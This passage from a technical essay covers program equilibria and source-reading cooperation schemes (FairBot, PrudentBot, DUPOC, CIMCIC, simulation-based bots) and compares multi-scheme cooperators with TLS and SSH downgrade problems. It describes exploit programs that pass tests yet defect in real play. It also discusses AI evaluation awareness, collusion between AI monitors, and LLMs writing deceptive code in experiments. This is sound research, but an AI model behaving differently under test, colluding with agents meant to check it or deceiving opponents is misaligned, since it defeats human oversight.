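An operator who tested with OpenSSH 10.5 would have missed both losses, because that client switches to the remaining hybrid. Testing with Go's client would have revealed only the removal of ML-KEM, and testing with OpenSSH 9.6 only the removal of NTRU Prime. Han argues that testing with any single client in this population could not have revealed both. Testing with one client of each kind would work here, but not always. In a TLS test, two clients with the same capabilities got different results after Han moved the hybrid one place down the server's list, because one sent two key shares in its first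 message and the other sent only one.

None of these cases is a downgrade attack, because nobody interferes with the messages. The peers reach the mode that their settings call for, the transcripts match, and the signatures are valid, so the downgrade protections in TLS have nothing to detect. Users have no reason to complain because the connection still works. Since version 10.1, OpenSSH has warned users when a connection lacks post-quantum protection, but it still connects, and the server records nothing.

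Clients could catch many of these losses by remembering what they received before. Browsers already do this for encryption as a whole through HTTP Strict Transport Security, which lets a website tell the browser to refuse unencrypted connections for a set period. A client could likewise refuse ordinary key exchange with a server that had promised a hybrid. In Han's SSH tests, every client that lost its protection would have noticed if it had remembered its own earlier connection to the server. A first connection would still be unprotected, and an operator who had to withdraw a faulty hybrid would lock out returning clients until the promise expired.

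## Schemes by which source-reading programs cooperate, 1984–2026

Unlike a TLS client and server, programs in a program game exchange no messages and do not have to agree on a scheme. Two programs can therefore cooperate using different schemes, as long as each one's recognizer accepts the other program.

### Exact copies

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls McAfee and Howard's exact-copy program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs.

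```
CliqueBot(other):
    if other == my own source code: cooperate
    else: defect
```

If CliqueBot cooperates, the other program is also CliqueBot. That program has received the same input and makes the same comparison, so it cooperates too. No program can therefore defect against CliqueBot while CliqueBot cooperates, which is what Barasz and colleagues mean by calling an agent unexploitable.

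In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz used text comparison to prove that, in any game, programs can sustain every set of payoffs that the players could reach with independent strategies, provided that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) restates this result.

These equilibria are fragile, however. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld says that two people who write the program separately might produce versions that differ by one extra space. One program might also test whether the two are equal while the other tests whether they are different. In either case the programs defect against each other, although their authors had the same idea. Barasz and colleagues considered giving CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs. But its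 author would have to list only programs that cooperate with the new version, and those programs would need some way to recognize it.

Looser text checks give no guarantee that the opponent will cooperate. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. As he remembered it, the winning program contained the right words and defected anyway.

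### FairBot

Instead of comparing texts, a program could run its opponent to see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another, and neither finishes. Vladimir Slepnev avoided this problem with a program that looks for a mathematical proof. Barasz and colleagues published it as FairBot.

```
FairBot(other):
    if PA proves "other cooperates with FairBot": cooperate
    else: defect
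```

PA stands for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can also express statements about what a program will do.

FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof in PA that the other program will cooperate with it, so it cannot be exploited as long as PA proves only true statements. The proof has to be about FairBot's own code, because a proof that the opponent cooperates with some other program would not protect FairBot.

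Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, because of a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This is hard to predict from their rule. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, which seems as consistent with mutual defection as with mutual cooperation. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, and around 95% expected the search for a proof to fail and the programs to defect.

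### Löb's theorem and a proof of cooperation

Write □P for the statement "PA proves P". Löb's theorem is then

if PA proves (□P → P), then PA proves P

The statement □P → P means "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only for statements P that it can prove anyway. For example, a consistent PA cannot prove "0 = 1", so it also cannot prove that "0 = 1" would be true if it were provable. Proving that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel had shown to be impossible.

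For FairBot, the theorem turns a circular argument into a valid one. Barasz and colleagues consider two FairBots whose source code may differ. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so PA proves □A → B. In the same way, PA proves □B → A.
2. Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
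3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" has a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

A proof that both programs will cooperate therefore exists. Both find it and cooperate. The same argument does not work for mutual defection, because FairBot has no rule that makes it defect when it finds a proof of defection.

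Critch and colleagues outline how the proof of Löb's theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." If the agents verify the sentence, they can also verify that they will cooperate, which makes them cooperate. The sentence is therefore true. This argument is itself a proof of the sentence, so the agents can verify it, and they cooperate.

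The five steps do not depend on how the programs are written. Two FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and they can even use different systems of axioms if those systems have enough in common.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns 3 when it could have earned 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault and correct it in PrudentBot, which adds a second test of how the opponent would act against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

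```
PrudentBot(other):
    if PA proves "other cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "other defects against DefectBot": cooperate
    else: defect
```

The first test makes PrudentBot unexploitable, and the second lets it exploit programs that cooperate with everyone. PrudentBot cooperates only if both tests pass, just as an attacker must break both methods in a hybrid key exchange, so the second test cannot make PrudentBot easier to exploit.

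PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only because it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot will cooperate. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, since an inconsistent PA would prove everything, but PA+1 can easily prove this. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it could no longer cooperate with copies of itself.

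### Proofs of limited length

No computer can run FairBot exactly as written, because no program can decide for every statement whether PA proves it. Andrew Critch limited the length of the proof and called the resulting program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

```
DUPOC(k)(other):
    for each text of at most k characters:
        if it is a valid proof that
           other cooperates with DUPOC(k): cooperate
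    defect
```

DUPOC(k) is unexploitable for every value of k, but if k is too small, it misses proofs and defects against programs that would have cooperated. In 2019 Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate once k is large enough. The theorem does not say how large k must be.

The search as written is too slow to be practical, since a 64-character alphabet allows about 4 × 10^180 texts of exactly 100 characters. But Critch and colleagues point out that the result does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. DUPOC can still defect against a cooperator with tangled code, because it defects whenever it cannot prove the other program's cooperation within the limit.

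CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses the default and loses the protection. It searches for a proof that the opponent will defect and cooperates if it finds none. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CUPOD(10), which searches only proofs of up to ten characters, meets DefectBot, which always defects. No proof that DefectBot defects is that short, so CUPOD cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Two copies of CUPOD with a large limit defect against each other, for the same reason that two copies of DUPOC cooperate.

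Until November 2026, nobody had worked out what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues then solved the problem for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They set up the system so that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two must take opposite actions when they meet. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

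Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. The work also exposed a mistake about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues had given an "easy" example in which DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, DIMCID defects against every opponent. Experts can misjudge even a recognizer a few lines long, which is a good reason to prove a recognizer sound before relying on it.

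### CIMCIC and other definitions of fairness

Critch and colleagues also designed a program called CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent".

```
CIMCIC(k)(other):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows that
       "if CIMCIC(k) cooperates, other cooperates too": cooperate
    else: defect
```

CIMCIC is also unexploitable. It cooperates only if it has proved that its cooperation implies its opponent's, so whenever it cooperates, the opponent must too. Critch's theorem also shows that for large k, CIMCIC cooperates with both itself and DUPOC, so two copies don't get stuck waiting for each other to commit.

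FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. CIMCIC needs to prove only a weaker statement, that if it cooperates, the other program will too. The two tests are equivalent when there is no limit on proof length.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| FairBot | P if and only if □Q |
| CIMCIC | P if and only if □(P → Q) |
| James Payor's version | P if and only if □(□P → Q) |

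Replacing P in CIMCIC's rule with FairBot's condition, □Q, turns the right-hand side into □(□Q → Q), which is equivalent to □Q by Löb's theorem. FairBot's condition therefore satisfies CIMCIC's rule. By a theorem of provability logic (the branch of logic that studies □), a rule of this form has only one solution, so the two rules are equivalent. A similar substitution works for Payor's version.

Payor's rule also makes mutual cooperation easier to understand. The 2026 post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* explains it in terms of betrayal, which means defecting against someone who provably cooperates. A fair player cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will not betray it. If it can prove that the opponent will cooperate, it can also prove that the opponent will not betray it, so it cooperates. Fair players therefore never betray anyone. When two of them meet, each can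 prove this about the other, so both cooperate. This argument does not use Löb's theorem, which is needed only to show that the new definition of fairness matches the old one.

Such coincidences prompted another 2026 post, *is there only one fairbot*, which suggests that FairBot may be the only unexploitable program that cooperates with itself, among those that decide purely by what PA can prove about the current game. A reader confirmed this for rules without nested □s, but found a counterexample among the rest, "P if and only if □□Q", which requires a proof that a proof exists. A program with this rule is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. But PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot, defects against this program, because PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency to show that the program defects against DefectBot. Two recognizers can therefore be equally safe and look almost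 identical, yet be able to cooperate with different partners.

### Simulation with a random stopping point

Proofs are of little use against a program that nobody can analyze, such as a large neural network. In 2019 Oesterheld returned to the idea of running the opponent. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, avoids the endless regress because it has a small chance of cooperating without running the opponent.

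```
ε-grounded FairBot(other):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run other against ε-grounded FairBot
               and copy its action
```

When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another with probability 1 − ε. Eventually a program cooperates without simulating its opponent, and every program above it in the chain copies that action. With ε = 0.1, this takes nine simulations on average, and both players always cooperate.

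The protection is weaker than with a proof. Suppose the opponent cooperates at random with probability q. A simulation shows only one sample of its behavior, and the opponent may act differently in the real game. The FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the payoffs from the table at the start, the opponent's average payoff works out as

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q

For ε = 0.1, an opponent that always defects gets 1.3, one that flips a coin gets 2.15, and one that always cooperates gets 3. The coin flipper exploits the FairBot in 27.5% of games but gets less than it would by always cooperating. The formula also shows that ε must not exceed 2/3, because above that 2 − 3ε is negative and an opponent gets more by defecting than by cooperating.

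A proof makes exploitation impossible, whereas the ε-grounded FairBot only makes it unprofitable, which is enough against an opponent that wants a high score for itself. An opponent that only wants to do harm can still defect every time. At ε = 0.1, the FairBot then averages 0.9, slightly less than the 1 it would get by always defecting.

With three players, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. Cooper and colleagues note that if each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. For ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so after ten rounds one simulation has led to about 357 on average. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, does not always help, because a program that sees the second player defect cannot determine whether that player defected first or was punishing the third.

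Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. A program counts the numbers before the first one below ε, here three, and behaves as if three rounds of a repeated game had already been played. To find out what happened in those rounds, it runs all the programs, including itself, with one, two or three numbers removed from the front of the sequence. A program whose sequence begins with 0.04 acts immediately, so the process stops.

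With this method, programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold that player down to. The programs don't need to use the same ε, but they do need a shared source of randomness. Without one, no simulation-based programs can match Tennenholtz's result in full. For small ε, the programs are certain to finish, but their average running time is infinite because the number of simulations grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

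### Four schemes that work together

In 2022 Oesterheld asked what happens when the two players choose different schemes. He considered FairBot (which Critch calls DUPOC), CIMCIC, the ε-grounded FairBot and PrudentBot_θ, a slightly modified PrudentBot. The original PrudentBot requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot_θ requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ.

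Oesterheld's theorem has two conditions:

0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε

If both hold, any two of the four programs cooperate with each other, and neither player can gain by switching to a different program. Earlier work had covered FairBot with PrudentBot and FairBot with CIMCIC, and Oesterheld proved the remaining four combinations. The proof for FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot is short. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates unconditionally or copies FairBot. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates. By Löb's theorem, these two statements imply that both programs cooperate.

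The second condition comes from PrudentBot's extra test. With ε = 0.1, the ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 0.9. The table compares a threshold below 0.9 with one above it.

| | θ = 0.85 | θ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot's extra test | Passes, since 0.9 ≥ 0.85 | Fails, since 0.9 < 0.95 |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects |
| ε-grounded FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability 0.1 |
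| PrudentBot's average payoff | 3 | 1.3 |
| ε-grounded FairBot's average payoff | 3 | 0.9 |

At exactly θ = 0.9 the two still cooperate. With the stricter threshold, PrudentBot scores 1.7 points less and gets no extra protection, because its first test already rules out exploitation. A designer who does not know the other player's ε could choose θ = 1/3, which works for every ε the theorem allows.

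Agents that use any of the four schemes therefore cooperate with one another without negotiating, so an attacker has no list of options to shorten. Adding the other three schemes' recognizers would gain an agent nothing when it deals with agents that use those schemes. This weakens the case for an agent that supports several schemes, at least while the theorem's assumptions hold.

Exact copying does not work with any of the four. Even the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CliqueBot only when it cooperates without checking what its opponent does. If another agent added a recognizer for CliqueBot's code, it would cooperate with CliqueBot, but CliqueBot would still defect because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

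The theorem assumes that programs can search through proofs of any length. Duclaux and colleagues studied a PrudentBot limited to proofs of k characters and found that whether it cooperates with DUPOC, CIMCIC and itself depends on an unsolved problem. To pass PrudentBot's second test, DUPOC(k) must provably defect against DefectBot. It defects only because its own search of length k fails, and a proof of that failure might need more than k characters. The original PrudentBot used a stronger set of axioms for this step, but a limited program can only search longer proofs. The programs cooperate if the necessary proofs fit within k characters, and both defect otherwise.

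Such a failure would not let either player exploit the other, but it would give designers a reason to add recognizers after all.

### Programs that see each other only partly

All these schemes assume that each program sees the other's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues relaxed this assumption by giving each program only a probability for each program it might be facing. They had in mind AI agents that know only each other's model family, or can question one another without seeing the code. The researchers worried that agents meant to check each other's work might collude, in which case mutual cooperation would be the bad outcome.

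They adapted DUPOC to this setting by adding a caution level, α:

```
total = 0
for each program p that the opponent might be:
    if a proof of at most k characters shows that
       p would cooperate with me: total = total + probability of p
if total ≥ α: cooperate, else: defect
```

Suppose α = 0.8 and, based on the program's information, there is an 85% chance that the opponent is a provable cooperator and a 15% chance that it is DefectBot. The program cooperates, and gets 0 if the opponent is DefectBot. The proofs are still correct, but they may be about the wrong program. They also assume that the opponent has identified this program exactly, which may not be true. The adapted DUPOC is therefore no longer unexploitable.

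Duclaux and colleagues tested how much programs need to know about each other to cooperate, using a library of eight programs that included DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes, from 0 (no information) to 1 (certainty). With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is three bits, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits of information. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium when programs that behave alike are the hardest to tell apart.

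| Caution level α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency needed | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |

They also simulated populations in which successful programs become more common. At α = 0.8, no population reached full cooperation at a transparency of 0.47, and every one did at 0.48. The exact values depend on the eight programs in the library, but the trade-off is probably more general. A cautious agent risks less when it misidentifies an opponent, but it needs to know more about its opponents before it can cooperate at all.

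The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Their example is black-box testing, in which an agent observes only how its opponent behaves on a set of test inputs. The opponent's designer can then write a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others. The tests can deter this only if the program cannot distinguish them from the real game.

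## How a peer can choose an agent's weakest recognizer

An agent that relies on tests is vulnerable to a program that cooperates during the tests and defects in the real game. Adding a better way to recognize partners may not help, because the agent may still cooperate with a program that passes the old tests. Suppose a multi-scheme cooperator, M, has three recognizers, R1, R2 and R3, and tries them from strongest to weakest.

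No published work appears to compare an agent like this with a server open to TLS downgrade attacks. The arguments and calculations below are therefore new reasoning from published definitions, except for results credited to particular authors.

### When M is exploitable

M is exploitable exactly when at least one of its recognizers accepts a program that defects against M. If R3 accepts such a program, M cooperates with it even if R1 and R2 reject it. Conversely, M cooperates only when a recognizer accepts the other program, so if M cooperates with a defector, at least one recognizer must have accepted it.

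In symbols, let A_i be the set of programs that R_i accepts, and let K be the set of programs that cooperate with M. Then M is unexploitable if and only if

A_1 ∪ A_2 ∪ A_3 ⊆ K

The union lies inside K only if each of the three sets does, so every recognizer has to be sound. A designer can add any number of sound recognizers without making M exploitable, but one unsound recognizer is enough to make it exploitable.

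Putting R3 last does not make it safer. A program that fails R1 and R2 still goes on to R3, where the earlier rejections do not count against it. In TLS, the order of preference protects honest peers, because two peers that both prefer a strong cipher suite will choose it unless somebody interferes. An exploiter wants M to reach R3, so it can write a program that R1 and R2 will reject.

Whether a recognizer is sound depends on the agent that uses it. Critch and colleagues proved that DUPOC and CIMCIC are unexploitable, and their argument also applies to M, because if a correct proof system proves that the other program will cooperate with M, that program will cooperate. But the proof has to be about all of M, including its three recognizers. A recognizer that was sound in an earlier agent may be unsound in M, because a peer can cooperate with the earlier agent and still defect against M.

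Recognizers that only make exploitation unprofitable do not combine as safely as sound ones. The ε-grounded FairBot, which usually runs its opponent once and copies the result, is an example. With ε = 0.1, an opponent that cooperates at random 80% of the time averages 2.66 points against it, less than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. Now suppose that M runs the opponent twice and cooperates if either run ends in cooperation. M then cooperates with probability

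0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.964

The same opponent now averages 3.09, so it gains by defecting a fifth of the time, and M averages 2.44. Either simulation would deter this if M used it alone, but using both gives the opponent two chances to pass.

### The other player as the attacker

The other player can exploit M without a man in the middle, because it writes the program that M examines and can design that program to pass R3.

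| | TLS downgrade attack | Exploiting M |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone on the network between two honest peers | The other player |
| What the attacker controls | Messages in transit | The whole program that M reads |
| What the attacker has to break | Usually a weak algorithm, sometimes within seconds | Nothing, if a recognizer accepts a defector |
| Evidence of tampering | The peers' records of the handshake may differ | None, because nobody has altered anything |

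The exploiter has to know or guess what R3 accepts. In a one-shot program game, the players submit their programs at the same time. The exploiter's program can read M's code when it runs, but by then it cannot change its own text, which M is also reading. The author's task is much easier if M's code is already public or the two players meet repeatedly.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies the closest published problem to this one. It looks at bargaining games, in which both players want an agreement but prefer different ones. In one game, each player chooses one of two options. If both choose the first, player 1 gets four points and player 2 gets one. If both choose the second, each gets two. If their choices differ, neither gets any. Player 1 can defend the first option because its total is higher, and player 2 can defend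 the second because it is equal.

An agent that accepts either principle avoids a mismatch, but if player 1 is flexible and player 2 insists on equality, player 1 gets 2 instead of 4. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between robust cooperation and exploitability. Player 2 gains by refusing every option but one, much like a TLS peer that falsely claims to support only a weak cipher suite. The flexible player still gets more than it would without an agreement, whereas M gets 0 from an exploiter when it would have got 1 by defecting.

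*Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (2021) draws a different comparison with security, arguing that several prominent cooperation methods have weaknesses like those that adversarial attacks exploit in other machine-learning systems.

### A copy-only program on the list

Suppose R3 accepts the text of CliqueBot. A designer might add this test because CliqueBot is the oldest known example of a cooperative program. M then cooperates with CliqueBot, but CliqueBot defects because M is not a copy of it. CliqueBot gets 4 and M gets 0. Without R3, each would get 1.

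CliqueBot's author need not have intended this, or even have known that M existed. R3 correctly identifies the program, and CliqueBot does cooperate with its copies, but the designer wrongly inferred that CliqueBot would also cooperate with M.

Two designers cannot solve the problem by pasting each program's full text into the other, because a program is longer than any other program whose full text it contains. The designers could instead have each program reconstruct the other's text, or compare only certain parts of it. Comparing parts is sound only if those parts determine what the program does.

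### A proof about the wrong game

Now suppose R3 looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with FairBot. A programmer could create this test by accident, by copying FairBot's code into M and leaving the reference to FairBot unchanged. Barasz and colleagues describe an agent that uses only this test, which they call JustBot, and note that a program like the following can exploit it:

```
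Impostor(other):
    if other == FairBot's source code: cooperate
    else: defect
```

Peano arithmetic (PA) can easily prove that Impostor cooperates with FairBot, since the proof involves only one comparison. R3 therefore accepts Impostor, and M cooperates. But Impostor defects, because M's code is not FairBot's.

The proof is correct, but nobody is playing the game it describes. Logjam clients made a similar mistake when they accepted a genuine signature from an export handshake as evidence about an ordinary one. Unlike the honest server in Logjam, Impostor's author created the misleading evidence deliberately.

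JustBot has some protection that M may lack. Barasz and colleagues show that modal agents, which decide only from what they can prove about their opponent's behavior, cannot exploit it. JustBot and FairBot behave identically, because each cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. A modal agent that cooperates with FairBot therefore also cooperates with JustBot.

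M's other recognizers can make M behave differently from FairBot, and a modal agent may then be able to exploit M. Suppose R1 searches in PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent, for a proof of cooperation with M.

1. Let Z be a program that cooperates if PA is consistent and defects otherwise. PA+1 can prove that Z cooperates but PA cannot, so M cooperates with Z and FairBot defects against it.
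2. Let W be a program that cooperates with an opponent if PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against Z.
3. W cooperates with FairBot, and PA can prove this. R3 therefore accepts W, and M cooperates.
4. W defects against M, because M cooperates with Z.

R1 is sound, and M would be unexploitable if it used R1 alone. But R1 also lets W distinguish M from FairBot, so more opponents can exploit the flaw in R3.

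The post *yet more modal combat* proposes an agent that avoids this kind of error because it reasons only about the game it is in. The agent uses two proof systems, one weaker than the other. It defects if the weaker system proves that the opponent will cooperate, cooperates if only the stronger system proves this, and defects if neither does. The agent is unexploitable as long as the stronger system proves only true statements.

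The fault in R3 affects every recognizer that considers only how a program behaves toward third parties. Take any program Y that such a recognizer accepts, and write another:

```
Twin(other):
    if other == M's source code: defect
    else: do what Y does against other
```

Twin behaves like Y in every game except the one against M, so the recognizer accepts Twin too. This kind of recognizer is therefore unsound unless it rejects every program. Duclaux and colleagues call changes like Twin's "undetectable deviations". PrudentBot's test against DefectBot is safe because PrudentBot also requires a proof about the actual game.

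### Niceness probes

*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a post from August 2026, describes an attempt to recognize partners by a general property. The post calls a program nice if it does not try to exploit opponents that it expects to cooperate. An agent that cooperated with nice programs and defected against all others would itself be nice, so a population of such agents ought to cooperate. The author hoped that testing for niceness would avoid the long chains of simulations that the ε-grounded FairBot can produce, but could not make the approach work.

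The simplest probe runs the other program against CooperateBot and accepts the program if it cooperates. The post gives a program that defeats this test, shown here in simplified form:

```
AntiSimulator(other):
    try: return other(nothing)
    if that causes an error: defect
```

CooperateBot ignores its input, so it cooperates even when it is given no program to read. AntiSimulator calls it this way, copies its action, and passes the test. In the real game, AntiSimulator also calls M without a program. M tries to run the missing program, which causes an error, and AntiSimulator defects. AntiSimulator does not need a list of known tests, because this trick detects any opponent that never looks at its input.

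The post concludes that a program can always detect a test that uses a naive strategy, and that fixing this fault would not help. The Twin program supports a broader conclusion, because a program can single out M no matter how sophisticated the test opponents are. Duclaux and colleagues connect the problem with evaluation awareness in AI systems, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may act differently.

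The post's second probe edits the other program's code before analyzing it. Wherever the program runs its opponent, the probe replaces the result with "cooperate". It accepts the program if the edited version can no longer defect. The ε-grounded FairBot passes, because it defects only when its simulation returns "defect", and the edit removes that possibility. But so does this program:

```
AntiInspector(other):
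    if other(DefectBot) == cooperate: cooperate
    else: defect
```

After the edit the condition is always true, so the probe finds that AntiInspector cannot defect. In the real game, AntiInspector runs M against DefectBot. M defects, which is the right move against DefectBot, and AntiInspector then defects against M. AntiInspector would have cooperated if M had cooperated with DefectBot.

The proposed repair replaces only calls in which a program runs its opponent against itself. AntiInspector then fails because its call to DefectBot stays in the code. However, a program could disguise a relevant call by first giving its opponent a second name, so the repair works only if programmers accept restrictions on how they write their programs.

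Even the repaired probe does not recognize a copy of itself. The copy never runs its opponent directly, so the probe has no call to replace. The analysis cannot determine what the copy will do, so the two defect against each other. If the probe instead assumed that any program inspecting its opponent had found a cooperator, an exploiter could rewrite M's code as "return defect", inspect the rewritten code, and defect on the basis of that result.

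Niceness is also a weaker property than the one M needs. The post describes BudgetBot, which copies what its opponent does in a simulation but defects if the simulation takes more than a second. The probe correctly classifies BudgetBot as nice, and M cooperates. If simulating M takes too long, BudgetBot defects and M gets 0, although nobody designed BudgetBot to exploit anyone.

### When a weak recognizer pays

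An unsound recognizer can still be worth having if it lets an agent cooperate with enough new partners. Suppose a share h of M's peers can cooperate with M only through R3, and a share e would exploit R3. With the payoffs from the table at the start, R3 changes M's results as follows.

| Peers | Share | M's payoff without R3 | M's payoff with R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners that only R3 accepts | h | 1 | 3 |
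| Exploiters of R3 | e | 1 | 0 |
| All others | 1 − h − e | Unchanged | Unchanged |

M gains two points from each new partner and loses one to each exploiter, so the average gain per game is

2h − e

If 10% of peers are new partners and 5% are exploiters, M gains 0.15 points per game. R3 pays as long as there are fewer than two exploiters for each new partner. With other payoffs, the general formula is

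h × (reward − punishment) − e × (punishment − sucker's payoff)

where the reward is what each player gets for mutual cooperation, the punishment is what each gets for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff is what a cooperator gets against a defector.

M never gains by recognizing CliqueBot's text, because no version of CliqueBot cooperates with M. That makes h zero and the gain −e, where e is the share of CliqueBots. Under Oesterheld's assumptions, h is also zero among agents that use the four compatible schemes, as long as M already has a sound recognizer for one of those schemes.

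The check for cooperation with FairBot may do better if M limits the length of its proofs. FairBot's code is short, so a proof about it may fit within the limit even when a proof about the much longer M does not. R3 would then accept some real partners that the sound recognizers miss. Whether accepting them is worth the risk depends on how often M meets programs like Impostor.

### When exploiters adapt

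The formula treats h and e as fixed, but R3 gives peers a reason to change. A peer that cooperates with M gets 3 but could get 4 by exploiting R3, even if M's sound recognizers already accept it. If such a peer switches, M's payoff against it falls from 3 to 0, a loss of three points instead of one. The peer may lose little elsewhere by switching, because a program like Twin treats everyone except M as before.

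Let s be the share of peers that already cooperate with M through its sound recognizers. Without R3, M gets 3 from these and 1 from everyone else, which averages

3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s

Adding R3 raises the average to 1 + 2s + 2h − e. Suppose that a fraction a of all peers, spread evenly across the groups, then switches to exploiting R3. M gets nothing from them, so its average becomes

(1 − a) × (1 + 2s + 2h − e)

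With s = 60%, h = 10% and e = 5%, M averages 2.20 without R3. The table shows its average with R3.

| Peers that switch to exploiting R3 | 0% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M's average payoff | 2.35 | 2.23 | 2.12 | 1.18 | 0 |

R3 no longer benefits M once about 6.4% of peers have switched. In the worst case, M loses 2.20 points per game, compared with an initial gain of 0.15. An agent that already has many partners has more to lose, so a weak recognizer is a worse choice for it than for an agent with few.

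Exploiters can also spread without anyone deliberately switching. Suppose R3's users start with nine honest partners for every exploiter, and both types multiply in proportion to what they earn from M. Honest partners earn 3 and exploiters earn 4, so the ratio of exploiters to partners grows by a third each generation. The ratio passes two to one in the eleventh generation, which makes 2h − e negative. If exploiters earned 5 instead of 4, the ratio would pass two to one in the sixth.

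Programmers and language models can adapt faster than that. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi-K2 write Python programs for both players in a repeated program game over ten stages. Before each new stage, the model could read the program its opponent had used in the previous one. GPT-4o then judged how the new program related to the opponent's old one. From the second stage on, it classified only 9.9% of the new programs as developed independently of the opponent's.

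The experimenters gave each player one of three goals. Some were to maximize their score, some were to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others could deceive their opponents where it helped. The experimenters told the players who were allowed to deceive that opponents would read their code and could be misled by its logic or presentation. These players tried to exploit opponents most often, and only they often used feints, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. The cooperative players relied mostly on countermeasures.

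The deceptive and score-maximizing players exploited the cooperative ones to some degree, but the deceptive players did not score much higher than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate evolution, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, the score-maximizing players took over.

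In the Prisoner's Dilemma part of the study, each stage had ten rounds, so a program could retaliate against a defector before the stage ended. The model soon settled on simple programs that reciprocated cooperation, and it relied less on reading the opponent's code. M plays only once and cannot retaliate, so the experiment probably understates how much M would lose through an unsound recognizer. It is still good evidence that opponents adapt quickly.

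Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether models could tell from a program's code if it would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right for 84.2% of 239 programs, even after they replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. A model that can predict behavior this well could probably also look for a recognizer's mistakes, so making M's code hard to read would offer little protection.

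### How other programs respond to a new recognizer

Adding a recognizer changes M's code, and peers that read the code may respond differently. Let c be the share of peers that cooperated with M before the change and defect afterwards. If M defects against them as well, it loses two points in each of these games, and the total gain becomes

2h − e − 2c

Even a sound recognizer, for which e is zero, can therefore leave M worse off.

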